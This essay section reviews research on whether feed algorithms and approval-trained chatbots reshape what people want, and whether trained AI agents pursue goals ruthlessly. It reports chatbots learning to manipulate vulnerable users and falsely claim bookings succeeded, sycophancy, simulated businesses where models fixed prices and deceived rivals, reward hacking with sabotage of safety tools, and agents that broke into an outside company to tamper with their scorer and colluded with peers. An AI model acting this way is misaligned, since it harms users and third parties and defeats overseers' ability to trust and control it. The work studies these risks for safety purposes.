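The advantage was small. A crude alternative recommended at random for the first third of the session, then stuck with the most successful source, and got about as many clicks. Yet the trained recommender learned the tampering strategy every time the researchers retrained it.

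Both simulations support the claim that training can reward influence, and they show that ordinary training methods will find a way to influence people that increases reward, without anyone suggesting it. They can't show that real people respond like the simulated ones. Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which influence would increase reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that posts from the other side harden people's views. There is some evidence for this, but *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) cites one field experiment in which such exposure increased polarisation and another in which it reduced it.

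### Whether engagement ranking gives people what they want

Most large platforms rank posts by how likely a user is to click, reply, share or linger. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) examines what this kind of ranking selects, using 806 Twitter users recruited in February 2023. For each user, the researchers collected the ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm ranked highest and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets without knowing which set each came from.

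The tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much ratings typically vary). They also expressed more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24, and left readers feeling worse about those opponents, by 0.17. Overall, readers wanted to see tweets like the algorithm's very slightly more than the recent ones, but for political tweets they preferred the recent ones by 0.18 standard deviations.

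This is evidence that a system in everyday use affects how people feel, at least for a moment. It also counts somewhat against the idea that Twitter's algorithm had rewritten its users' wants. Muehlhauser and Helm's machine would leave people wanting exactly what it supplies, but Twitter's users said they would have preferred other political tweets. Twitter's earlier internal tests had still found that algorithmic ranking kept people on the platform longer. A system rewarded for holding attention can therefore do well even when people say they want something other than what it shows them.

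Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each user's tweets by what the user said they wanted. The new selection was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the user's political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, so they couldn't tell whether users would have welcomed civil tweets from their opponents.

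### Experiments on real feeds

Milli and colleagues measured reactions to single tweets, which may fade within minutes. Experiments that change people's feeds for weeks or months are a better test of lasting influence. Most measure political opinions, or how warmly people feel towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. These are the closest things to wants that researchers have measured in large studies.

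Two of the largest experiments took place on Meta's platforms around the 2020 US election, and neither found an effect on attitudes. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, moved Facebook and Instagram users from the usual algorithm to a feed that showed the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but over three months their political knowledge, positions on issues and hostility towards the other party did not change significantly.

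Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, kept the algorithm but had it show 23,377 users fewer posts from people and pages that shared their politics. Such posts made up 36% of their feeds, compared with 54% in the control group. After three months, the researchers found no detectable change on any of eight attitude measures, and they could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations. Users were also more likely to engage with the like-minded posts they still saw. Perhaps their tastes had not changed and they were making the most of a smaller supply, though the remaining posts may have been the most appealing ones.

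The people in these experiments had already been using the feed algorithm, possibly for years. Turning it off could have no effect because it had already changed them and the change lasted. The results therefore don't rule out that feed algorithms change people.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, tested this on X, as Twitter is now called. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 US users to the algorithmic feed or the chronological one for seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed before, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off. The table gives the changes in percentage points:

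| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gives priority to policy issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off were. The algorithm promoted conservative posts, and some users began to follow conservative activists and kept following them after it was switched off (last row), which may explain the difference. Switching it on or off did not change which party people supported or how they felt about the other party.

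This field experiment gives stronger evidence than the others that a system in everyday use can shift something like wants, because it changed people's policy priorities. The effect comes from about 1,200 people who had chosen to avoid the algorithm, so it may differ for other people.

The study doesn't show that higher engagement is the reason X's algorithm shifts people's opinions. Engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations when the algorithm was turned on, but a feed that picks livelier posts would raise engagement even among people whose opinions never changed. Evidence would be needed that the newly conservative users engaged more because of their new opinions, and that this had influenced the algorithm's training.

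### Whether hostility pays

In the summer of 2024, Piccardi and colleagues studied the incentive by deliberately changing the attitudes of 1,256 X users to see whether engagement followed. A browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic acts. After leaving feeds unchanged for three days, it moved these posts down for some users and added more of them for others.

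A week later, people who had seen fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and those who had seen more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. The researchers compare each change to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. Anger and sadness also changed in the expected directions while people were reading, but those effects were gone by the end of the experiment.

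Neither group differed significantly from its controls in time spent on X, posts shared or posts liked, although sharing and liking tended to be higher with more hostility. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. If this holds more widely, maximising engagement favours showing people politics but only weakly favours making them hate their opponents.

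A larger experiment also found small effects. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) changed the feeds of about 6,700 of their 9,386 participants on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. Each of these people got one of five new rankings, which favoured constructive posts, reliable news or posts that appeal to both parties. Across all five rankings, hostility between parties fell by about 0.03 standard deviations, and the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 degrees.

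The new, less divisive rankings reduced use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and Reddit by 0.2, but increased use of X by 0.32. People also reported slightly worse experiences on social media, and the rankings had no detectable effect on their well-being, knowledge of the news or empathy for the other side. Stray and colleagues could change feeds only in desktop browsers, and they expect the effect to be larger if a platform used such a ranking for everyone.

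In both experiments, researchers chose the direction of the change. The experiments confirm that ranking can slightly shift how people feel, but neither tested whether a commercial system had learned to do this to increase its own reward.

### Chatbots that learn from approval

A chatbot can adapt every sentence to the person reading it, and developers can train it directly on that person's approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of such training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model from Meta. Other language models played the users and rated each conversation thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on those ratings and repeated the process several times.

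In one setting, users told the chatbot about a temptation, such as taking drugs, and rated it higher if it encouraged them, which it soon learned to do. The researchers then had only 2% of users give higher ratings for encouragement, and described those users as gullible or over-reliant on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to recognise them from these descriptions and encouraged their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else sensible advice. It scored the same as the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

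This is manipulation aimed at vulnerable people, but it doesn't change what they want, because they already had these wishes. Two other settings come closer to changing people's wants.

In the first, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as smoking for the first time. If they went ahead, they enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and far more users went ahead. Much as in the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, the chatbot gains by turning people into more satisfied raters. Williams and colleagues admit that the set-up is unrealistic.

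In the other, users asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool always failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk them out of the trip instead, with questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" This is a very small-scale version of the desire-rewriting machine, because the chatbot tried to make users stop wanting something it could not supply.

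The researchers then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it more often talked people out of travelling. The result fits the earlier argument that blocking easier ways to cheat makes people the easiest part of the process to change. The filter reduced harmful behaviour in some other settings. Mixing in ordinary safety training data improved the model's scores on the standard tests but otherwise helped little, even when it made up three quarters of the data.

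The experiment is good evidence that training on approval can reward manipulation and that a small model can learn it quickly. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned similar behaviour. But the researchers picked situations where they expected trouble, and no real person took part. Training over conversations of up to ten steps was also unstable and produced no more harm than training over one or two, so the experiment provides little evidence about slow changes in what people want. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues (2024) in which real people gave the ratings, and training on their approval led models to mislead them about factual and coding questions. That study concerns changes in what people believe rather than what they want, and the stakes were much lower.

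### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Researchers call this *sycophancy*. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company focused too much on short-term feedback. A few days later, OpenAI explained more fully that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI saying that the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

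According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because real users rated it well in trials. Users' approval had also shaped the model itself.

The episode is the clearest case of a widely used system that behaved worse because its training rewarded approval. OpenAI was cautious about the exact cause because the update also changed the model's memory and how fresh its data was, which it thought might have contributed. The model learned to agree with people, but nothing in OpenAI's account indicates that it changed what they wanted or that training had rewarded it for doing so.

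OpenAI's remedy included weighting users' long-term satisfaction much more heavily, which should discourage flattery that people later regret. But in Carroll and colleagues' calculations, a longer horizon also makes it worthwhile for a system to change what someone wants. Measuring satisfaction over months would reward a chatbot for any lasting increase, whether it came from helping people or from making them easier to please.

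Flattery might also change people even if training doesn't reward the change itself. Suppose someone plans to apologise to a friend after a quarrel, but a flattering chatbot convinces them that they were in the right, so they drop the plan. If they then give the chatbot a thumbs-up, training on ratings rewards the flattery that changed their plan.

But the thumbs-up may come from the flattery alone, with the change of plan as a side effect. Training would then favour the same behaviour even if that behaviour changed nobody's intentions, and by Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition this would not be tampering.

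No study described here, of feeds or chatbots, has shown that a system in everyday use changes people's wants because it gains from the change. There is better evidence that feeds can shift real people's attitudes, usually by a small amount, and that training on clicks or approval can reward influence, at least with simulated users.

### Whether any system makes wants more consistent

Muehlhauser and Helm expected their machine to rewrite people partly because human preferences contradict each other. None of these studies shows a system making real people's wants more consistent. In some, the system becomes more agreeable, and in the simulations, users become easier to satisfy. But a person who is easy to satisfy can still have inconsistent preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

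Nyhan and colleagues measured ideological consistency, which their change to the feed did not affect. But this kind of consistency is how closely a person's opinions line up with one political side. Someone who wants both lower taxes and stricter gun laws has mixed politics, but those wants don't contradict each other.

The 2022 simulation by Carroll and colleagues comes nearest. Its users chose partly at random, and the researchers made their choices less random in two regions of taste. A number β controlled this, with a peak of 1 in one region and 4 in the other. Suppose that two items are equally common and one is worth a point more to the user. The chance of choosing the better one is:

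e^β / (e^β + 1)

This comes to 73% when β is 1 and 98% when it is 4. A recommender gets more engagement from users who reliably pick what they like, so it had an incentive to make people more predictable by moving them towards those regions. This resembles the incentive in the thought experiment, but the researchers built it into the simulation, and the users' underlying tastes were never circular.

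People may also become more consistent even if no system is designed to make them so. *Constructive Alignment* reviews psychological research in which people value an option more after choosing it and less after rejecting it, especially if their original preference was weak. A chatbot or feed that constantly asks people to choose might therefore firm up vague wants. Researchers could test this by having people compare options in sets of three, such as the villa, the bungalow and the tent, before and after months of using a system, and counting how many of their preferences run in a circle.

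## Whether trained systems pursue one goal ruthlessly

A paperclip maximiser wants more of one thing, gives no weight to anything else, and keeps its goal whatever people tell it. Some trained AI systems have lied, cheated and broken into other people's computers in pursuit of a profit or a score. How closely they resemble the thought experiment depends on what made them do it:

| Possible cause | What one would expect to see |
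| --- | --- |
| The instruction | A model acts ruthlessly when someone tells it to maximise something, and stops when the instruction changes |
| Training | Models that receive the same instruction behave differently, because their training rewarded different habits |
| A lasting goal | A model pursues the same end in unrelated tasks, against its instructions, and even at the expense of the task in hand |

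The causes can combine. For example, an instruction to make money may bring out a tendency to lie that a model learned in training. It still matters which cause is responsible, because people can withdraw an instruction and retrain a habit, but a machine with a lasting goal has a reason to resist both.

### Scoring points instead of finishing the race

*Specification gaming* means scoring well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not intend. In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a system trained to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. Players are supposed to finish the course quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the way. The system found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it drove in circles to hit them. Although its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the course, the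 system scored about 20% more than human players did on average.

Like the paperclip maximiser, the boat was indifferent to everything outside its score, but it could only steer. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) warns that optimising a stand-in for what designers want might also lead a system to ignore side effects or seek power. Testing this requires a system that can do more than steer a boat.

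### A model told to make money

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a language model such options and a single goal. The model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It looks for suppliers online, negotiates with them by email, sets prices and handles refund requests. Some suppliers try to cheat it. The machine's location costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the model fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

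The instructions tell the model that its primary goal is to maximise its profits and bank balance, and it will be "judged solely" on the balance at the end. Some versions also told it to do whatever it took. Keeping a promise or paying a refund therefore counts only if it affects the balance. Such acts are much like the attributes left out of the robot's objective in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. In a second version of the test, the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can write to each other, but each is scored separately.

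In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into an average of about $8,000 while running a simulated vending machine business. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* recounts that, in the Arena, the model also organised a price-fixing cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It sent competitors to expensive suppliers, then denied this when it came up months later in the simulation. When rivals ran short of stock, it sold them chocolate bars at a large markup.

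Claude Opus 5 played six Arena games in July against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3. According to Inc. Russia, Sol proposed the first cartel, under which nobody would sell drinks that cost $1.50 for less than $2.15. As soon as the others agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14, which reduced Opus's water sales to zero overnight. Opus matched the price the next day, and Sol complained to the simulated management that Opus had broken the agreement and should be fined or disqualified. Management accepted complaints but never acted on them.

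Opus 5 behaved worse overall. It broke 11 truces in the six games, while Sol broke two and Kimi one, and it invented rival quotes to get lower prices from suppliers. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across all six games. It identified price fixing as a possible violation of American antitrust law but later proposed similar arrangements. It also planned to install a second machine, although its job was to run one.

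These models did much of what the theory of instrumental convergence predicts a profit maximiser would do. They acquired more than their assigned job required and treated other parties as means or obstacles. But people do the same when they play Monopoly ruthlessly, and we don't usually infer that they would treat their neighbours that way.

### The same test, different models

If the instruction alone made models ruthless, every capable model should have behaved in much the same way. Andon Labs' results from 2026 show large differences, even between models from one company:

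| Model and month | Conduct in the simulated business |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Fixed prices, misled rivals and exploited those in trouble |
| Claude Opus 4.8, May | Fixed prices less often than earlier models, and had largely stopped deceiving others |
| Claude Fable 5, June | Lied to a supplier and planned to make a rival dependent on it |
| Claude Opus 5, July | Broke truces, invented quotes and ignored refund requests |
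| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, September | Formed no cartels, but all three deceived suppliers |

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes that model as better aligned than its predecessors but less successful at the task. Less than two weeks later, Fable 5 returned to the earlier models' conduct. It falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price, and wrote that it saw a chance to lock a rival "into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* adds that the model was the only one of three in the Arena to start a price-fixing scheme, and that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations.

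Training most likely explains these differences, because the models faced the same kind of test with the same kind of goal. The pattern is also evidence that ruthlessness does not simply increase with capability, since the later Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.6. Dishonesty does not guarantee a higher profit either. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had agreed, yet it finished with an average of $9,235, less than Opus 5 had made. GPT-6 Sol, which kept goods it had not paid for, averaged $14,428.

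The researchers regard the results more as individual observations than as a sound basis for ranking models by reliability. They also acknowledge that the models knew they were in a simulation. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, replies that people usually know the difference between a game and real life, but nobody has shown that current models do.

Models can be wrong about whether they are in a simulation. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found four models that had reached the open internet during tests, some of which attacked real outside systems. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the company had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it. The instruction explains much of the models' behaviour, since they were doing what the test asked and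 believed that no one could get hurt, but the victims were real.

### When the business is real

Models that ran real businesses have so far been much less ruthless. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Its instruction to generate profits by stocking popular products was almost identical to one in Vending-Bench 2, but it lost money and let the staff talk it into steep discounts. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that it also claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. In a later trial at the *Wall Street Journal*, Claude bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ran out of money.

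These were weaker models than the ones that formed cartels, and one could argue that they lacked the skill to be ruthless. A test from December 2026 used much stronger ones. For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five real businesses. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, explains that each business had $1,000, a bank account, a website and no human help. All 15 lost money:

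| Model | Sales in all five businesses | Average loss per business |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Astra came first because it spent the least, buying only $65 of advertising per business. It was also cautious about accepting other websites' terms of service. The rules may explain some of this good behaviour, because they banned unsolicited messages to potential customers and required easy refunds. The 77 hours also left little time for a long dispute with a supplier. Still, three of the strongest public models had real money and an explicit profit goal, and they did not pursue profit at the expense of everything else.

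None of these comparisons changes only the instruction. The real shops differ from the simulated ones in the model, the rules and the stakes. Andon Labs could isolate the effect of the instruction by running one model through the same simulated year twice, first with the usual instruction and then with an added request to treat people fairly.

### Losing track of the second objective

A designer worried about a single goal might give the model several. In *BioBlue* (2025), Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested whether two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, could balance several objectives. Researchers often suppose that language models are less prone to runaway maximisation than older systems trained purely by reward. *BioBlue* cites He and colleagues' *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), among others, for this hypothesis.

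Each model went through four tasks ten times, for 100 steps at a time:

- harvesting a resource that grows back faster if the model leaves plenty of it
- keeping one quantity near a target while random changes push it up and down
- keeping two such quantities near their targets
- dividing up to ten units per step between two goals, each of which yields less the more it has already received

At every step, the model received its whole history and a separate score for each objective. Unlike the boat race, these tasks contained no loophole, so the behaviour the designers wanted also earned the most reward.

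Both models kept a single quantity near its target. With two quantities, they often did well for dozens of steps and then let one grow unchecked. In one run, GPT-4o mini had to keep both quantities within 10 units of 100. Starting at step 31, it added 15 units to the second quantity, then 20, then 25, and kept increasing the amount with a few interruptions. At step 99 it added 325, which left the quantity 10,984 units above its target. Under the task's rules, it earned 325 points for consumption at that step and lost 109,840 for the excess.

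In a run of the fourth task, Claude 3.5 Haiku started by splitting its ten units fairly evenly. By step 11 it was giving all ten to the first goal, and it did so until the end. The reward for adding units to a goal is the logarithm, to base 1.01, of the new total divided by the old one. At the last step, the first goal's total rose from 1,066 to 1,076, while the second goal's stood at 154:

- ten units for the first goal earned log₁.₀₁(1,076/1,066), or about 0.9 points
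- ten units for the second goal would have earned log₁.₀₁(164/154), or about 6.3 points

The penalty for imbalance at that step was 460 points. A reminder about balance in the instructions improved performance on this task, but the failures still occurred.

This behaviour only superficially resembles that of the paperclip maximiser, because a maximiser takes the action that scores highest and these models gave up enormous amounts of reward. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that a model may copy the pattern of its own recent answers, or fall back on a habit of maximising when it is unsure. They also suggest that its training may have added separate rewards linearly, which favours putting all effort into one of them, as in the earlier sum for paperclips and human goods.

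Copying seems the best explanation of the run that went 15, 20, 25, because a system trained to predict the next item in a text would continue that sequence in the same way. If so, a model can keep increasing one quantity without having any goal. A warehouse could fill up with paperclips either way, but whether the system has a goal affects the remedy and how hard it would resist being stopped. Pihlakas and Kuriakose give no overall failure rates, and much more capable models have since replaced the two they tested.

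### Whether reward becomes the goal

Developers train many models by rewarding successful behaviour, and those models often game their tasks. In his essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner, first author on the power-seeking theorems, argued against concluding that such models want reward the way the paperclip maximiser wants paperclips. In his view, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, so what a network comes to pursue depends on which computations were there to strengthen.

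Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. Suppose designers reward a robot for eating pizza. A robot that had come to want pizza would choose pizza without reward over reward without pizza, so it would not be a reward optimizer.

He returned to the subject after people asked whether widespread "reward hacking" had proved him wrong. Writing as TurnTrout, he points out that Amodei and colleagues used that term in 2016 for two different things. In specification gaming, a model gets a high score in an unintended way, for example by writing the expected test answers into a program instead of solving the problem. In reward optimisation, it tries to increase the score for its own sake, for example by overwriting the code that calculates it. He thinks almost all the behaviour researchers had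 observed until then was specification gaming. In one Anthropic experiment, researchers tried to lead Claude step by step towards modifying its own reward function, and it did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

A model's written reasoning also does not establish that it is a reward optimiser, which would require it to value reward for its own sake. If it writes that it should do something "to get higher reward", it may just mean doing well. It may also be repeating how AIs in its training text talk, or it may want reward as a means to something else.

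In 2022 Turner thought a system was very unlikely to come to want reward, because it would acquire other aims before it knew what reward was. He is now less confident, because language models learn about reward from text before anyone rewards them. That text includes claims that clever AIs always pursue reward, and training could strengthen thoughts of pursuing it. He still predicts that ordinary training will not spontaneously produce a system that interferes with its reward signal and picks reward over the task in more than 70% of clear choices, across many kinds of task.

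His 2022 essay covers only policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network so that behaviour that scored well becomes more likely. That restriction does not exclude systems that pursue reward, because a network trained this way can learn to plan, and it might plan to get reward.

The evidence most awkward for Turner comes from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a paper that Anthropic published in November 2025. The researchers trained an experimental model in programming environments that the company used to develop Claude, and the model learned to cheat. In its private reasoning, it stated that its goal was to maximise reward, which IBTimes UK used for its headline, *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*. The model also hid its intentions, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety tools, though nobody had trained it to do so.

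Although the model appears to describe itself as a reward maximiser, a desire for reward alone would not explain the rest of its conduct, because helping a malicious user earns no reward for a programming task. The researchers' hypothesis, quoted in *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), is that the model had learned from its training text to associate cheating with other bad behaviour. When they added a line to the training instructions that made cheating acceptable, cheating no longer led to the wider misconduct. The blog post that quotes this finding objects that changing the wording of a prompt does not fix the problem.

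That may be a fair comment on safety, but the result supports Turner's more basic claim. The reward was the same with and without the extra line, yet the models turned out very differently, so reward cannot have been the only thing that determined what they pursued.

### Agents that broke rules for a score

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the safety research group Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts from the week of the attack. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately had exchanged messages to help one another cheat, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

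The agents' written reasoning shows that their most common reason for joining the attack was to find out how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it. They had already found a way to cheat on the test, but they wrongly feared that the scorer would fail them if the cheating was obvious. Other agents wanted solutions to particular tasks or access to shared computing resources. The agents seldom seemed to want to deceive people.

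This is the closest thing yet to instrumental convergence outside a simulation, because the agents attacked, to improve their scores, a company unrelated to their task. It also challenges the view that models only game specifications. Under Turner's own criteria, deceiving the process that assigns reward is interference with the reward signal, and many of these agents were trying to deceive their scorer. However, the agent that started the collaboration had concluded that its task had no legitimate solution, so its conduct doesn't show that it would have preferred a high score to a solved problem.

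Some agents deliberately ended their own runs so that the others could learn more about the scorer. This fits a goal that all the agents shared, since a paperclip maximiser would also sacrifice itself if that led to more paperclips. It also fits a simpler explanation suggested by Redwood Research, that training agents to work in teams may have given them a general habit of complying with other agents' requests and copying their behaviour. One agent recognised that attacking outside systems went beyond its assignment, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

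Anthropic described less dramatic incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, it worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the effects minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

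In many of these cases, the model appeared to be trying to finish its task. METR and Redwood Research described the main OpenAI model in the July attack as "highly persistent". Developers have good reason to reward persistence, because an agent that gives up at the first obstacle is little use for a job that takes a day. But a rule can also be an obstacle, and a model trained to get past obstacles may not learn which ones to respect.

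Companies have responded mainly with better containment and monitoring. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system that detects a model's attempts to escape a test, blocks them and alerts a person. The company searched recent tests run inside its own containment tools and found no case of a model breaking out, though models had exploited some configuration mistakes.

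### Cheating that depends on company

A paperclip maximiser would cheat whenever cheating produced more paperclips, whatever its neighbours did. Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026) describes agents that were much more likely to cheat when those around them did. Vaid ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated on their own, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate cheat and get away with it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those next to a cheating agent also cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

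The agents still tended to cheat after they had seen the teammate's cheat rejected, and they carried the habit over to new tasks. That looks more like imitation or a change in what seems normal than like the calculation of a score maximiser, which might start cheating after learning that a trick works.

It is less clear how much imitation contributed to the July attack. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents were unlikely to find the shared messages unless they were already exploring ways to cheat. So the group may have encouraged agents that were already considering cheating, rather than corrupting honest ones.

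Some agents object when others in their group cheat. tbreak summarises *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (September 2026), in which a group of agents worked on mathematical proofs. They solved 37 problems honestly before one of them found a way to get a false proof past the automatic checker. The trick spread through their shared library, and the group cleared the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents acted as whistleblowers. They examined the fakes, warned others, filed complaints and proposed stricter checks, but they had no means of stopping the cheats.

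### Competing dispositions, and how much anyone can rule out

If the same system can turn out to be either a cheat or a whistleblower, it probably does not have one overriding goal. Other evidence also suggests a mixture of dispositions. In case studies by Anthropic, models acted against a user's instructions for various reasons, such as to protect another model, influence an evaluation or steer a human colleague. They altered records and hid changes to programs, which is alarming, but a paperclip maximiser would not have so many different aims.

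Training, often combined with the instruction, therefore explains most of the ruthless behaviour seen so far. The instruction supplies the target, as when Andon Labs tells a model that only its bank balance counts. Training seems to determine how far the model will go to reach it, including whether it will lie or bypass restrictions on its access. No model in these tests or incidents clearly kept one goal across unrelated tasks and pursued it at their expense. The strongest candidate for such a goal is a general desire for high scores. Researchers could test for it by giving agents Turner's choice between solving a problem and getting a good mark.

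A lasting goal could also be hard to detect, because a model with one might behave well while it was weak, for the reasons Bostrom gave. The models that companies use internally are also often stronger than the ones outsiders can test. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and, according to The Decoder, documents dozens of further incidents. METR now wants companies to investigate what motives lay behind the most serious cases and how training produced those motives.

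METR has also reviewed Anthropic's assessments of its own models, including a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). In October 2026 METR reviewed the company's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and much less because of their training or the safeguards around them. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk.
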